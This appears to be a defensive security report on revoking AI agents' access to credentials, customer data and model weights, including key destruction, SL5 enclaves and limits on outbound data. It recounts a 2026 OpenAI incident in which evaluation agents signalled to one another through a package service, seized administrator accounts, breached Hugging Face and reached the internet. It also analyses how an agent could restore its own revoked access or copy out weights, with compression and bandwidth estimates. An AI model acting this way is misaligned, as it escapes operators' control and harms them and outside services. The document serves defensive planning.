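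Short token lifetimes also reduce the harm from waiting. If the $1 million of harm would build up evenly over six hours, at most about $42,000 of it would occur before a 15-minute token expires. With C still at $10,000, revoking the token early is worthwhile only if p is above about 19%. Below that, the operator can refuse the next renewal instead. This reasoning fails if a single request can do most of the harm, or if the agent can issue itself another token.

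An operator can estimate C and D before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advises companies to list their AI systems' keys, service accounts and delegation tokens, and to prepare a decision tree for containing an incident. The tree should show what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm could result from doing nothing.

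### OpenAI's decision of 27 June and its later rule

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something in its research environment was scanning for services that accept connections. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. By then the agents had two administrator accounts.

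ExploitGym's agents were supposed to attack software, so the scanning may have looked like part of the test. But the responders already knew that the agents were using the package service for something other than installing packages. They had to judge how much that mattered, which meant estimating D. Stopping one evaluation would have delayed some research. If that delay would have cost $10,000 and the responders saw a 10% chance of serious trouble, stopping was worthwhile for any D above $90,000. OpenAI hasn't published its actual costs, but it acknowledges in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

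OpenAI's August report describes a stricter rule. Monitoring programs examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

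Under this rule, the people who want the run to continue have to produce the evidence. That is a sensible default when a pause would do much less harm than a mistake, since the teams would otherwise have to prove misuse while it was going on. However, the rule interrupts more research, and staff who see many false alarms may start dismissing alarms too readily.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. The two administrator accounts appeared within 22 minutes of the break-in on 26 June. If notification and investigation each take the full half hour, an agent making ten requests a second will make 36,000 before it is paused. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The automatic suspension described earlier would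 stop the agent while notification and investigation take place.

The rule also covers only the agents' activity, so responders still have to revoke the agents' credentials separately.

OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also plans to decide in advance who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. This may matter as much as the time limit, because leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

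### Agents that run the identity system

Some companies want agents to manage access. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which agents read contracts and translate them into rules for who may access a network. A Vodafone manager says an agent can finish within a day work that typically takes an engineer several weeks.

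The trial has four safeguards. The system first runs each new policy without applying it. A person must approve high-risk identity changes, and the policy then goes live in stages. Testers also give the agents conflicting or incomplete data to expose mistakes.

Such an agent could undo its own revocation, like the coding agent described earlier that could edit a broker's policy. It could also give a second agent the power to restore its account. If two agents can each restore the other, revoking them one at a time may fail, so the operator has to disable both together.

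One solution is to let agents propose changes but not apply them. Thakker recommends this for agents that change infrastructure, with each change going through the same review as a human's. For the identity system, the reviewer has to be a person, or a program that the agent can't influence. Several people should also share an emergency account outside the agent's control, each holding part of its key.

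This creates a problem with speed, since an agent that manages security is useful partly because it can react at once. It seems reasonable to let it suspend other agents' access on its own, but not grant or restore access. A wrong suspension costs $100 in the example above, while a wrongly granted administrator account could cost far more. Someone who took over the agent could still suspend everybody, including the responders, so the operator has to exempt the emergency account and limit the number of suspensions. A limit of 50 an hour would keep the loss to $5,000 an hour.

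Requiring approval for everything would be safer in theory, but people would go back to approving by reflex. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an alternative that NIST gives as an example, a "flight plan" that limits what the agent may do and that a person approves in advance. A flight plan for the identity agent could let it renew existing permissions but require a person to approve new ones.

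### Official guidance on agent identity

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a set of questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They don't mention escrow. They list existing standards that might help, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which is used to create, update and revoke identities across several systems. One possible use case they give is an agent that takes security actions, which they consider riskier because security data is so sensitive.

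NIST received around 650 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity program, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new kinds of standards, but that more favoured building on existing ones.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. These principles support giving each agent its own credential, which also makes revoking one less disruptive.

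NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month, gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. The guidance advises operators to have ways to block or terminate agents quickly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should have policies for shutting agents down when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or show signs of tampering. This is a wise default, because an agent may itself have disabled the monitor.

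Before restarting the agents, operators should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the remaining risk. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet within hours of the restart on 7 July.

Under the practices, a control incident is one in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection. The distinction may help investigators, but it shouldn't delay revocation. If the reporting agent starts sending customer records to a stranger, the operator has to revoke its access before anyone knows whether a hostile instruction was the cause.

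None of this guidance is binding, and NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but the project behind it was still at the planning stage in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

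## Withdrawing access to data by withholding or destroying its key

When the manager cancels the report, the company can block the agent from querying the database. But customer records may also be in backups, exported files and test systems, and someone would have to find those copies to delete them. If every copy is encrypted and the company controls the keys, it can make them all unreadable by withholding or destroying the keys, without having to find the copies.

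### Data keys and the key that locks them

Large systems usually encrypt data in layers. Each record has its own data key, and a central key encrypts, or locks, the data keys. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the method. For the customer database, it works like this:

1. The database creates a data key for a new record and encrypts the record with it.
2. The database sends the data key to a key service, which locks it with the central key and returns the locked version.
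3. The database stores the locked data key beside the encrypted record and discards the unlocked one.
4. When an agent asks for the record, the database sends the locked data key back to the key service. If the agent has permission, the service unlocks the data key and returns it.
5. The database decrypts the record and gives it to the agent.

The central key never leaves the key service, which may keep it in a hardware security module. The service handles only short keys, so it can protect a huge database without receiving the records. A company could encrypt the central key with another key, but AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that one key must eventually stay unencrypted so that the others can be decrypted.

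This design makes it easy to erase a whole database but hard to erase one customer's data. Every backup of a record includes its encrypted data key, so deleting that key from the live database leaves the copies in the backups. To erase one customer's data everywhere, the company needs a separate central key for that customer.

### Refusing to unlock

To cut off the reporting agent, an administrator removes its permission at the key service, which then stops unlocking data keys for it. Even if the agent has copied a file of encrypted records, it can't read any whose keys weren't already unlocked for it. If the administrator made a mistake, restoring the permission restores access.

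Each request to the key service has to identify the agent it is made for. If the database uses its own identity to decrypt every record, the operator can only withhold keys from the whole database, not from a single agent.

Refusing to unlock also has no effect on a data key that is already unlocked. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk. When a machine connects to the disk, the key service unlocks the disk's data key, and the machine's hardware keeps that key for as long as the disk stays connected. If an administrator disables the central key during that time, the machine can still read and write to the disk. The hardware discards the data key only when somebody disconnects the disk, and the next attempt to connect fails.

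If the customer database encrypts only its disk and not each record, disabling the central key doesn't stop the agent. The database keeps answering queries until somebody disconnects the disk, which cuts off every user. If each record has its own data key, refusing to unlock those keys stops the agent at the next record, provided the database doesn't keep unlocked keys for reuse.

### Destroying the key

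Destroying the central key goes further than refusing to unlock the data keys with it, because afterwards nobody, including the company, can unlock them. The idea comes from *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996). At the time, many institutions copied their whole file system to tape every month and kept the tapes forever. Deleting a file removed it from the disk but not from the tapes. To erase it completely, an operator had to mount the tapes one by one and might miss one.

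Boneh and Lipton's system encrypts each file with its own random key as it goes to tape. To erase the file from every tape, the system forgets the key. But the keys also need a backup, since a disk crash would otherwise make all the tapes useless, and a backup of the keys would bring back the ones the system had forgotten. Their solution has four steps:

1. The system keeps all the file keys in one file on the disk, called the key-file.
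2. At each backup, it creates a new master key, encrypts the key-file with it and writes the result to tape.
3. The operator writes the new master key on paper or a floppy disk and destroys the previous one.
4. When a user erases a file, the system deletes that file's key from the key-file.

Older tapes still contain a version of the key-file that includes the deleted key. The erasure is complete only after the next backup, when nobody has the master key that opens that version. If the system backs up daily, this happens within 24 hours.

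Users can also make old versions unreadable automatically. If a document gets a new key every month and the system keeps only the last 12 expired keys, copies more than about a year old can no longer be read.

The system doesn't cover copies of a file that the user made under another name. It also has a clean-up command that writes the keys of long-deleted files to tape unencrypted, after which nobody can erase the old copies of those files by forgetting a key.

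A few months after the paper appeared, Tim May objected in a mailing list post, *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk with the keys.

Destroying one short master key in a known place is much easier than finding every copy of every file, though May was right that somebody still has to delete something. The method fails as he predicted if someone also makes an ordinary backup of the key.

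### Whether destroying the key deletes the data

NIST calls this method cryptographic erase and gives its current guidance in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). According to a summary of the final version by BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, all the sensitive data must be encrypted with a strength of at least 128 bits. The operator must also erase all related keys, including those that encrypt other keys, and keep a detailed record of the operation.

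Trying every possible key of that strength, at a trillion keys a second, would take more than 10 billion billion years, so an attacker is much more likely to look for a surviving copy of the data or of a key. The claim that destroying the central key deletes the data depends on three assumptions about such copies.

Withholding or destroying a key blocks access to data only if no plaintext (readable) copy exists. In a July 2025 draft of their guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data was on a device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. If the company began encrypting its customer records in 2024, a backup from 2023 remains readable even without the key. Rows that the database has already decrypted for the reporting agent also remain readable.

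Destroying the central key cuts off access only if nobody kept an unlocked data key, which opens its record without the central key. If the agent's program saved 5,000 unlocked data keys along with an encrypted export, it can still open those 5,000 records after the company destroys the central key. The connected disk in AWS's example also stays readable until somebody disconnects it.

**Destroying the central key cuts off access only if no copy survives.** The draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase where keys have been backed up or put in escrow, unless the organisation is highly confident about where and how those copies were stored and managed. NIST says the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. Some companies create their own central key and import it into a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*,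 importing the same key again after it has been destroyed restores access to the data.

The claim is therefore too strong for data that an agent has used. Destroying every copy of the central key still makes a record unreadable wherever it exists only in encrypted form and nobody has kept its data key. If the reporting agent had read 2,000 of 200,000 records before the manager cancelled the report, and had copied the whole encrypted database to another machine, destroying the key would protect the other 198,000 records on that machine. The company would also lose access to those records unless it had first re-encrypted its own copy with a new key.

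### Recoverable keys and final erasure

A company that wants to be able to erase data permanently also wants to avoid losing it by accident. These goals conflict, Perlman (2005) explains in *The Ephemerizer*, because backup copies keep data available until it should expire but also make it hard to delete completely. Encrypting the data moves the conflict to the keys. In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman notes that it is hard to keep keys safe for a time and then reliably destroy every copy. She proposes giving this job to an outside party that needs only minimal trust.

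Cloud providers guard against accidental key destruction by delaying it. AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which nobody can use the key to encrypt or decrypt, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Google's default period is 30 days. Its *Key version states* page lists a range of 24 hours to 120 days for most keys, but customers have to choose the length when they create the key.

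Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* states that the service regularly backs up all key material. A key scheduled for destruction first goes through a waiting period, then takes 45 days to disappear from all of Google Cloud's active and backup systems. With the default settings, the whole process takes about 75 days. A company that runs its own hardware security modules through AWS has to delete the modules' backups itself, because they may still contain the key.

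A key stops working soon after someone schedules its destruction, so the delay before it is destroyed matters more for proving erasure than for stopping an agent. During that delay, though, anyone who can cancel the destruction can restore access to the data. If an agent has taken over an administrator account, as OpenAI's agents did, the operator has to remove that account so the agent can't use it to cancel the destruction.

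The waiting period also protects against agents. An agent with permission to destroy the central key could make the company's whole customer database permanently unreadable with one request. AWS doesn't record how much data a key has encrypted, so an administrator may not immediately realise how much would be lost. A 30-day wait and an alarm on attempts to use the key give the company time to notice.

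Splitting the key into shares eases the conflict between keeping a key and destroying it. Suppose each copy or share again has a 5% chance of being lost by accident, and a 2% chance of surviving when the operator tries to destroy it, independently of the others:

| How the company keeps the key | Chance of losing it by accident | Chance that it survives destruction |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
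| Three complete copies | 1 in 8,000 | 5.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.12% | About 1 in 13,000 |

Keeping extra copies of a key makes accidental loss less likely but leaves more places where the key can survive an attempt to destroy it. If the key is instead split into five shares, with at least three needed to reconstruct it, an attempt to destroy all five succeeds even if two survive.

Boneh and Lipton suggested that when a site stores its master key with outside servers, each server should create a new pair of keys every day and erase its old private keys. If restoring the master key takes three of five servers, two dishonest servers that keep their old keys can't restore an old master key.

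### Granting the key, one record or an answer

What the operator can take back also depends on what the agent received. The company could give the reporting agent the key itself, or only the right to request one decrypted record at a time or to ask questions and receive answers computed from the data.

| Grant | What the agent can still read after revocation | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
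| The key | Every encrypted copy it has or can find | Re-encrypt the live data with new keys and guard or destroy the old backups |
| One record at a time | The records it has already received | Remove the permission |
| Computed answers | The answers it has already received | Remove the permission |

Access is hardest to revoke when the agent has been given the key itself. Re-encrypting the live database stops the old key from decrypting it, but an agent that kept that key can still read a five-year-old backup tape if it obtains one.

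When the agent asks for one record at a time, the operator can also limit how fast it reads. With a limit of 100 records an hour, the six-hour job can expose at most 600 records. If the manager cancels after two hours, the agent has read at most 200. Without the limit, an agent making ten requests a second could have read 72,000 by then.

This guarantee depends on how the system counts:

- If the reporting agent and its two sub-agents each have their own limit, they can read 1,800 records between them.
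- If the count restarts at the beginning of every clock hour and the job runs from 12:30 to 18:30, it touches seven clock hours, so the agent can read 700. Adding a total limit of 600 prevents this.
- If one data key covers a file with 10,000 customers, unlocking it once exposes all of them. The limit has to count records, not unlocked keys.

An agent that is allowed to read only 600 of 200,000 records can't produce exact totals for all customers. It could estimate them from a random sample, or a trusted program could decrypt the records and return only the totals, as in the earlier broker example.

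Computed answers can still reveal individual records if the agent chooses the questions freely. It could ask for the total spending of all customers in a town, then for the total without one customer, and subtract to find what that customer spent. Refusing to answer questions about very small groups doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large. For a routine report, the safest approach is to let the agent ask only questions from a fixed list that the manager has approved.

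### What remains after the agent has read the data

If the agent receives readable records, they can end up in places that the central key doesn't protect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys how agents carry information into later tasks through memory, retrieved text, shared files and model updates. An entry can sit unused in storage and become relevant again when it is retrieved for a new task.

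Chen and colleagues' review covers 683 papers and is mainly about unsafe influences, such as a hostile instruction in an agent's memory, rather than customer records due for deletion. Most of the research deals with what enters memory, what the agent retrieves and how to contain a problem locally. The review found little evidence on whether repairing an entry also corrects everything the agent derived from it, or whether the repair lasts as the agent continues to learn. An operator therefore can't assume that deleting an entry also removes what the agent derived from it.

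Before the job begins, the company can add a few invented customers to the database, with unusual names and random six-digit reference numbers. If one of those names turns up later, some of the data is still there.

Stopping the agent's program clears its context window, the text in its working memory, but saved conversations may remain, and the model provider may keep its own logs. The operator has to delete the saved conversations and ask the provider to delete its copies. The operator can search its own storage for the invented customers, but usually has to rely on the provider's word or an audit to confirm that the provider's copies are gone. Asking the agent whether it still has the records is not a useful check, because it may answer no and then retrieve them from a saved conversation.

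Deleting the agent's notes is easy if they are all in one place, but harder if the agent has reworded some or passed them to its sub-agents. A search for the invented names would miss a note such as "the largest customer in Leeds is about to cancel", which contains none of them. After the search, the operator can therefore start the agent on a similar task and look at what it retrieves from memory.

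The company can also encrypt the agent's notes to make them easier to erase. Before the job starts, it creates a separate key to encrypt everything the agent will store, and it destroys that key when the job ends. This works only if the agent can't save notes anywhere else and can't read the key.

A search index may contain words from the records, or lists of numbers that represent the records' meaning. Deleting a record from the database doesn't necessarily delete its entry in the index. The most reliable remedy is to rebuild the index from data the company is still allowed to use, delete the old index, and then search the new one for the invented customers.

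Summaries are harder to trace, because people copy them into presentations and other databases. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that an AI system's outputs can go back into an organisation's records as if they were facts, and influence decisions after the organisation has withdrawn it. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Frimpong also notes that the public knows little about what happened inside Amazon after it dropped a biased hiring tool.

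To remove summaries later, the operator must keep a list, while the agent is working, of which records went into each one. The operator can then delete or recalculate each summary and check the result against the list. Some summaries can probably stay. For example, a count of new customers in a large region reveals little about any one customer, and the manager may still have permission to use it.

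If the company has used the agent's conversations to train a model, the records may have changed the model's weights, which contain no separate entry to delete. The surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before that training, and repeat the later training without the records. This can be expensive, and the company also has to withdraw every copy of the newer model. Adjusting the existing weights to reduce the influence of certain records is usually cheaper, but it is harder to tell whether it has worked.

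The operator can test a model by giving it the name of an invented customer and asking for that customer's reference number. A model that has never seen the number has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the data remains. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the data is gone, because the model may reveal the number in response to a differently worded question. If the company retrains from the checkpoint, it has better evidence because it can search a record of the training data for the deleted customers.

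## Model weights: withdrawing access and limiting copying

If the manager cancels the report early, the customers whose records the agent hasn't read are still safe. Model weights can't be partly protected in this way, because one set of files is the whole asset. Anyone who has those files and the model's code can run the model without its developer.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without spending that money, and can also remove its safety training using relatively few examples.

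Encryption protects weights in storage, but in practice a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, so a readable copy stays in its memory while the model runs. Developers also save many checkpoints during training and then make further versions of the model. Some of these may be almost as valuable as the finished model.

The size of model weights helps the defender because they take time to copy out, whereas an agent can leak an access token in one chat message. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes.

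### Querying, running, modifying and reading

An agent "with access to a model" may have any of four permissions, and an operator can withdraw each one separately.

| Permission | What the agent can do | What remains after the operator withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Send the model text and receive its output | The answers already received |
| Run | Start the model on a machine | Any copy of the model still running |
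| Modify | Change the weights by further training | The changed checkpoints |
| Read | Receive the numbers themselves | Every copy the agent has made |

Suppose a research agent is testing whether new training data makes a model better at arithmetic. It has to start a training job and run the resulting model on test questions. It can do both without receiving the weights by submitting its training code to a service that loads the weights, runs the job and returns the scores.

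Even for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, an agent can write a program that examines the weights, have someone approve it, and receive only the measurements. Very few research agents should therefore need permission to read weights. An operator who has never granted that permission can cut off the agent by refusing its queries and jobs, then stopping whatever is still running.

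An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the model may be able to copy the weights from disk or memory, so permission to run the model may amount to permission to read its weights. The four permissions are separate only if something outside the agent's control enforces the separation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which an attacker recovers approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time. Someone can also train a new model on the answers, though Brown and colleagues note that such imitations typically perform much worse than the original. Google DeepMind's paper recommends a narrow, hardened interface to the model, with rate limits on queries if this kind of extraction proves practical.

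### Whether an agent can reach the weights it runs on

The reporting agent runs on a model but has no access to that model's weights. Its program sends text to a provider's machines, which use the weights to generate text and send it back. The weights are never in the context window, and none of the agent's tools can open the provider's files.

The company can revoke the key that the reporting agent uses at the model provider. The agent then stops working because it can no longer query its own model, but this does not change how secure the provider's weights are.

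An agent that runs on a small open model stored on the same computer can probably read the weights like any other file if it has a tool for running commands. A research agent inside a developer's own network may also have storage permissions that happen to cover the checkpoints of its own model. Any agent that can read weights and send large amounts of data out could in principle copy a model, including the one it runs on.

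To find out whether an agent can access its own weights, the operator should check what its tools and credentials can reach. Asking the model is no substitute, because it may not have information about where its files are.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

The layered encryption described for customer records also works for weights. The key service can add a condition, which is that the machine requesting the key must prove what software it is running. The proof is called an attestation. With the features that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, require of AI accelerators, the processors that run large models, it could work like this:

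1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It records a fingerprint of everything it loads.
2. The key service sends the accelerator an unpredictable number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
3. The accelerator signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
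5. If they match, the service sends the key for the weights in a form that only this accelerator can decrypt.
6. The accelerator blocks the host computer from part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.

Then an agent that has taken over the host computer can't read the weights from the accelerator's memory. If it loads its own software onto the accelerator, the fingerprints change and the key service won't release the key.

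To withdraw access, the operator removes a machine or a software version from the approved list. The next request for the decryption key then fails, but an accelerator that is already running still has the decrypted weights. The operator has to stop the accelerator, or the approved software has to discard the weights regularly and request the key again. If the software does this every hour, withdrawal takes at most an hour.

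Attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that it is safe. If an approved program has a flaw that lets an agent copy memory, the fingerprints still match. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to combine several individually approved operations to get data out. They describe two possible defences, neither yet standard. The accelerator could check that operations run in an approved order, or the developer could allow only larger operations that somebody has verified as a whole.

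Current hardware doesn't meet all these requirements. According to the same document, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends partly on the host's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues add that most work on this kind of protection covers models in use. But training involves equally sensitive material, including checkpoints that represent months of computing.

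### The enclaves in the SL5 draft

The term SL5, short for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, and means security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard*, which is voluntary, is an attempt to turn that goal into requirements. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, and its first draft is dated March 2026.

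The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, so it has to accommodate research agents. It puts the most sensitive weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Its main rules for them are:

- **Location.** Each enclave is in a single facility and has no direct network connection to another enclave. Large transfers go by encrypted disk.
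- **Software.** Machines in an enclave run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively there.
- **People.** Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of the company's five clearance levels.
- **Outbound data.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. A research agent can therefore try out code quickly where there are no sensitive weights, and submit only finished code for testing and signing. The draft also suggests that a capable model inside an enclave could send out a high-level plan for less capable models to follow.

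An agent's access is much easier to withdraw if the agent never gets the weight files and uses only a narrow interface that the operator can close. This arrangement slows research, because any experiment that involves the weights has to wait for approval.

Requiring two people's approval makes sense for granting access but could delay an emergency shutdown. In its explanation of this control, which the draft reproduces, NIST tells organisations to consider that risk where safety requires an immediate response. One person should be able to withdraw an agent's access to weights, but restoring it should require two people's approval.

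The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically against it. It relies on defences against states that also apply to this threat. That seems reasonable for the limit on outbound data, which works the same way whoever is sending the data. It is less convincing for code approval, because a research agent may have written the code that people are approving.

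The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that reaching it takes at least five years, compared with two to three for the level below, and needs government support. By that estimate, a company that started that month would reach SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest.

### A device that holds the weights and returns only answers

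A hardware security module lets a program use a key without reading it. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar device for a whole model, called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, and its interface would allow little more than sending questions and receiving answers.

One area of the device's memory would hold the weights and could be written to only once. A second area would hold the questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from reaching the second area. The chip would have no general-purpose instructions for copying data, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than run the model.

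To cut off an agent, an operator would only have to stop the module from responding to it. Even an agent with administrator rights on the surrounding computer would have no command for reading the weights. The module would also be simpler than a general-purpose accelerator, so engineers might be able to prove more about its security.

The proposal is still far from a product. The module needs the power of a full AI accelerator, which is much harder to seal than the small chips in today's security modules. Its answers could also reveal something about the weights, and no theory yet guarantees a safe limit on that leakage, whereas decades of cryptographic research provide such guarantees for existing modules. The module only runs finished models, so it wouldn't protect weights during training, where research agents do much of their work.

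The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, who ranked the module eighth in importance and attestation-based protection fourth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose which recommendations are close to Irregular's business, and the module is not one of them.

### How long it takes for weights to leave

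If an operator limits how fast data can leave, the minimum time to copy a model out is its size divided by that limit. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes about 17 minutes, which is less than the half hour responders have to investigate an alert under OpenAI's rule.

A slow connection makes late revocation much less harmful. In the earlier example of a stolen token, the exposure window was 52 minutes. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could take about 31 megabytes in that time, or 0.003% of the terabyte.

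A thief may not have to send the whole terabyte through one connection, however. Let M be the size of the weights, c the factor by which the thief can compress them, f the fraction that is worth having, k the number of outlets, and r the rate of each. The time is then

T = (f × M) / (c × k × r)

The table applies these factors one after another to one terabyte.

| What has to leave | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
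|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| All of them, compressed to a sixteenth | 17 hours | 72 days |
| Half of that compressed copy | 8.7 hours | 36 days |
| The same half, through four outlets | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

**Compression.** Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by up to four times. Brown and colleagues found that a thief who is willing to repair the model afterwards can compress it further. They report compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold, which lowered its score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, from 56.5 to 54.9. However, they also give the compressed size as 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to 14-fold compression if the original used 16 bits.

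A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, lost much more. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and didn't test how well the model still worked. A factor of 16 is therefore a cautious assumption for planning, but it hasn't been established for the largest models.

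**Partial copies.** Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This seems right for most thefts, because a model with half its weights missing won't normally run. But the operator shouldn't rely on this, because a thief who already has a related model may be missing only part of the new one.

An operator that keeps several copies of the same weights has to limit the total rate at which data can leave all of them. If four enclaves each hold a copy and each is limited to 10 kilobytes a second, 40 kilobytes a second can leave in total.

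Time helps the defender only if someone is likely to notice the copying. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the operator has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, so the chance that a theft taking T days finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Chance of detection each day | Thief needs 9 days | Thief needs 3.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 31% |
| 1% | 91% | About 1 in 110,000 |

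Even at 10 kilobytes a second, a thief has almost a one-in-three chance of copying the whole terabyte if monitoring has only a 0.1% chance of catching the theft each day. The calculation doesn't account for faster copying being easier to notice, so it probably understates the benefit of good monitoring.

### What the limit costs, and what developers do now

The limit also applies to legitimate output. At about six bytes per English word, 10 kilobytes a second carries roughly 1,700 words a second. That may be enough for a research group but is far too little for a popular chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that 100 million people each generate ten pages a day, which comes to 3 terabytes a day. At that rate, the service sends out as much data every 29 hours as their 3.6-terabyte model contains. A thief controls only a small part of that traffic, but a limit on the total can do little to protect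 such a service.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the service's answers before they leave. Because text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress, the operator can then lower the limit on outgoing data without affecting users. The most capable model could also send only a few bits at a time, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, to a weaker model outside the service that writes the full text.

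The SL5 draft leaves the figure for the limit open but requires that hardware enforce it. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the operator needs other controls. The draft suggests reducing output by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or by combining results inside the enclave.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as preliminary and lists them among more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic aimed these controls at non-state attackers, so they are less demanding than those in the SL5 draft.

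In August 2026, OpenAI described new limits for its research environment. It is restricting outbound connections to a small set of approved destinations and blocking high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. Separate firewalls back up these rules, other controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits, and monitoring systems check for unusual volumes of data. The measures cover far more than weights, but they also close routes that could be used to copy weights out.

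### OpenAI's lock-down of July 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to withdraw access to a family of its own research models so that they couldn't run anywhere in the company while it investigated. Its report doesn't describe any theft of weights.

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| By 23 July | Shut down all known workloads that used the model family and locked its weights |
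| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main research model, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had only now identified |

OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints (encrypting them under new keys). Stopping the workloads ends current use, and moving the files prevents researchers and agents from loading them again. Rekeying makes the stored files unreadable with the old keys.

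As with customer records, new keys don't affect a copy that someone made earlier and can still open. Replacing only the central key also doesn't shut out anyone who kept an unlocked data key. OpenAI doesn't specify which keys it is replacing.

For six days after OpenAI reported that the workloads were shut down, one model from the family was still available. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint, which had little traffic. Searching for busy machines can find most running models quickly, but it is least likely to find the ones that few people remember.

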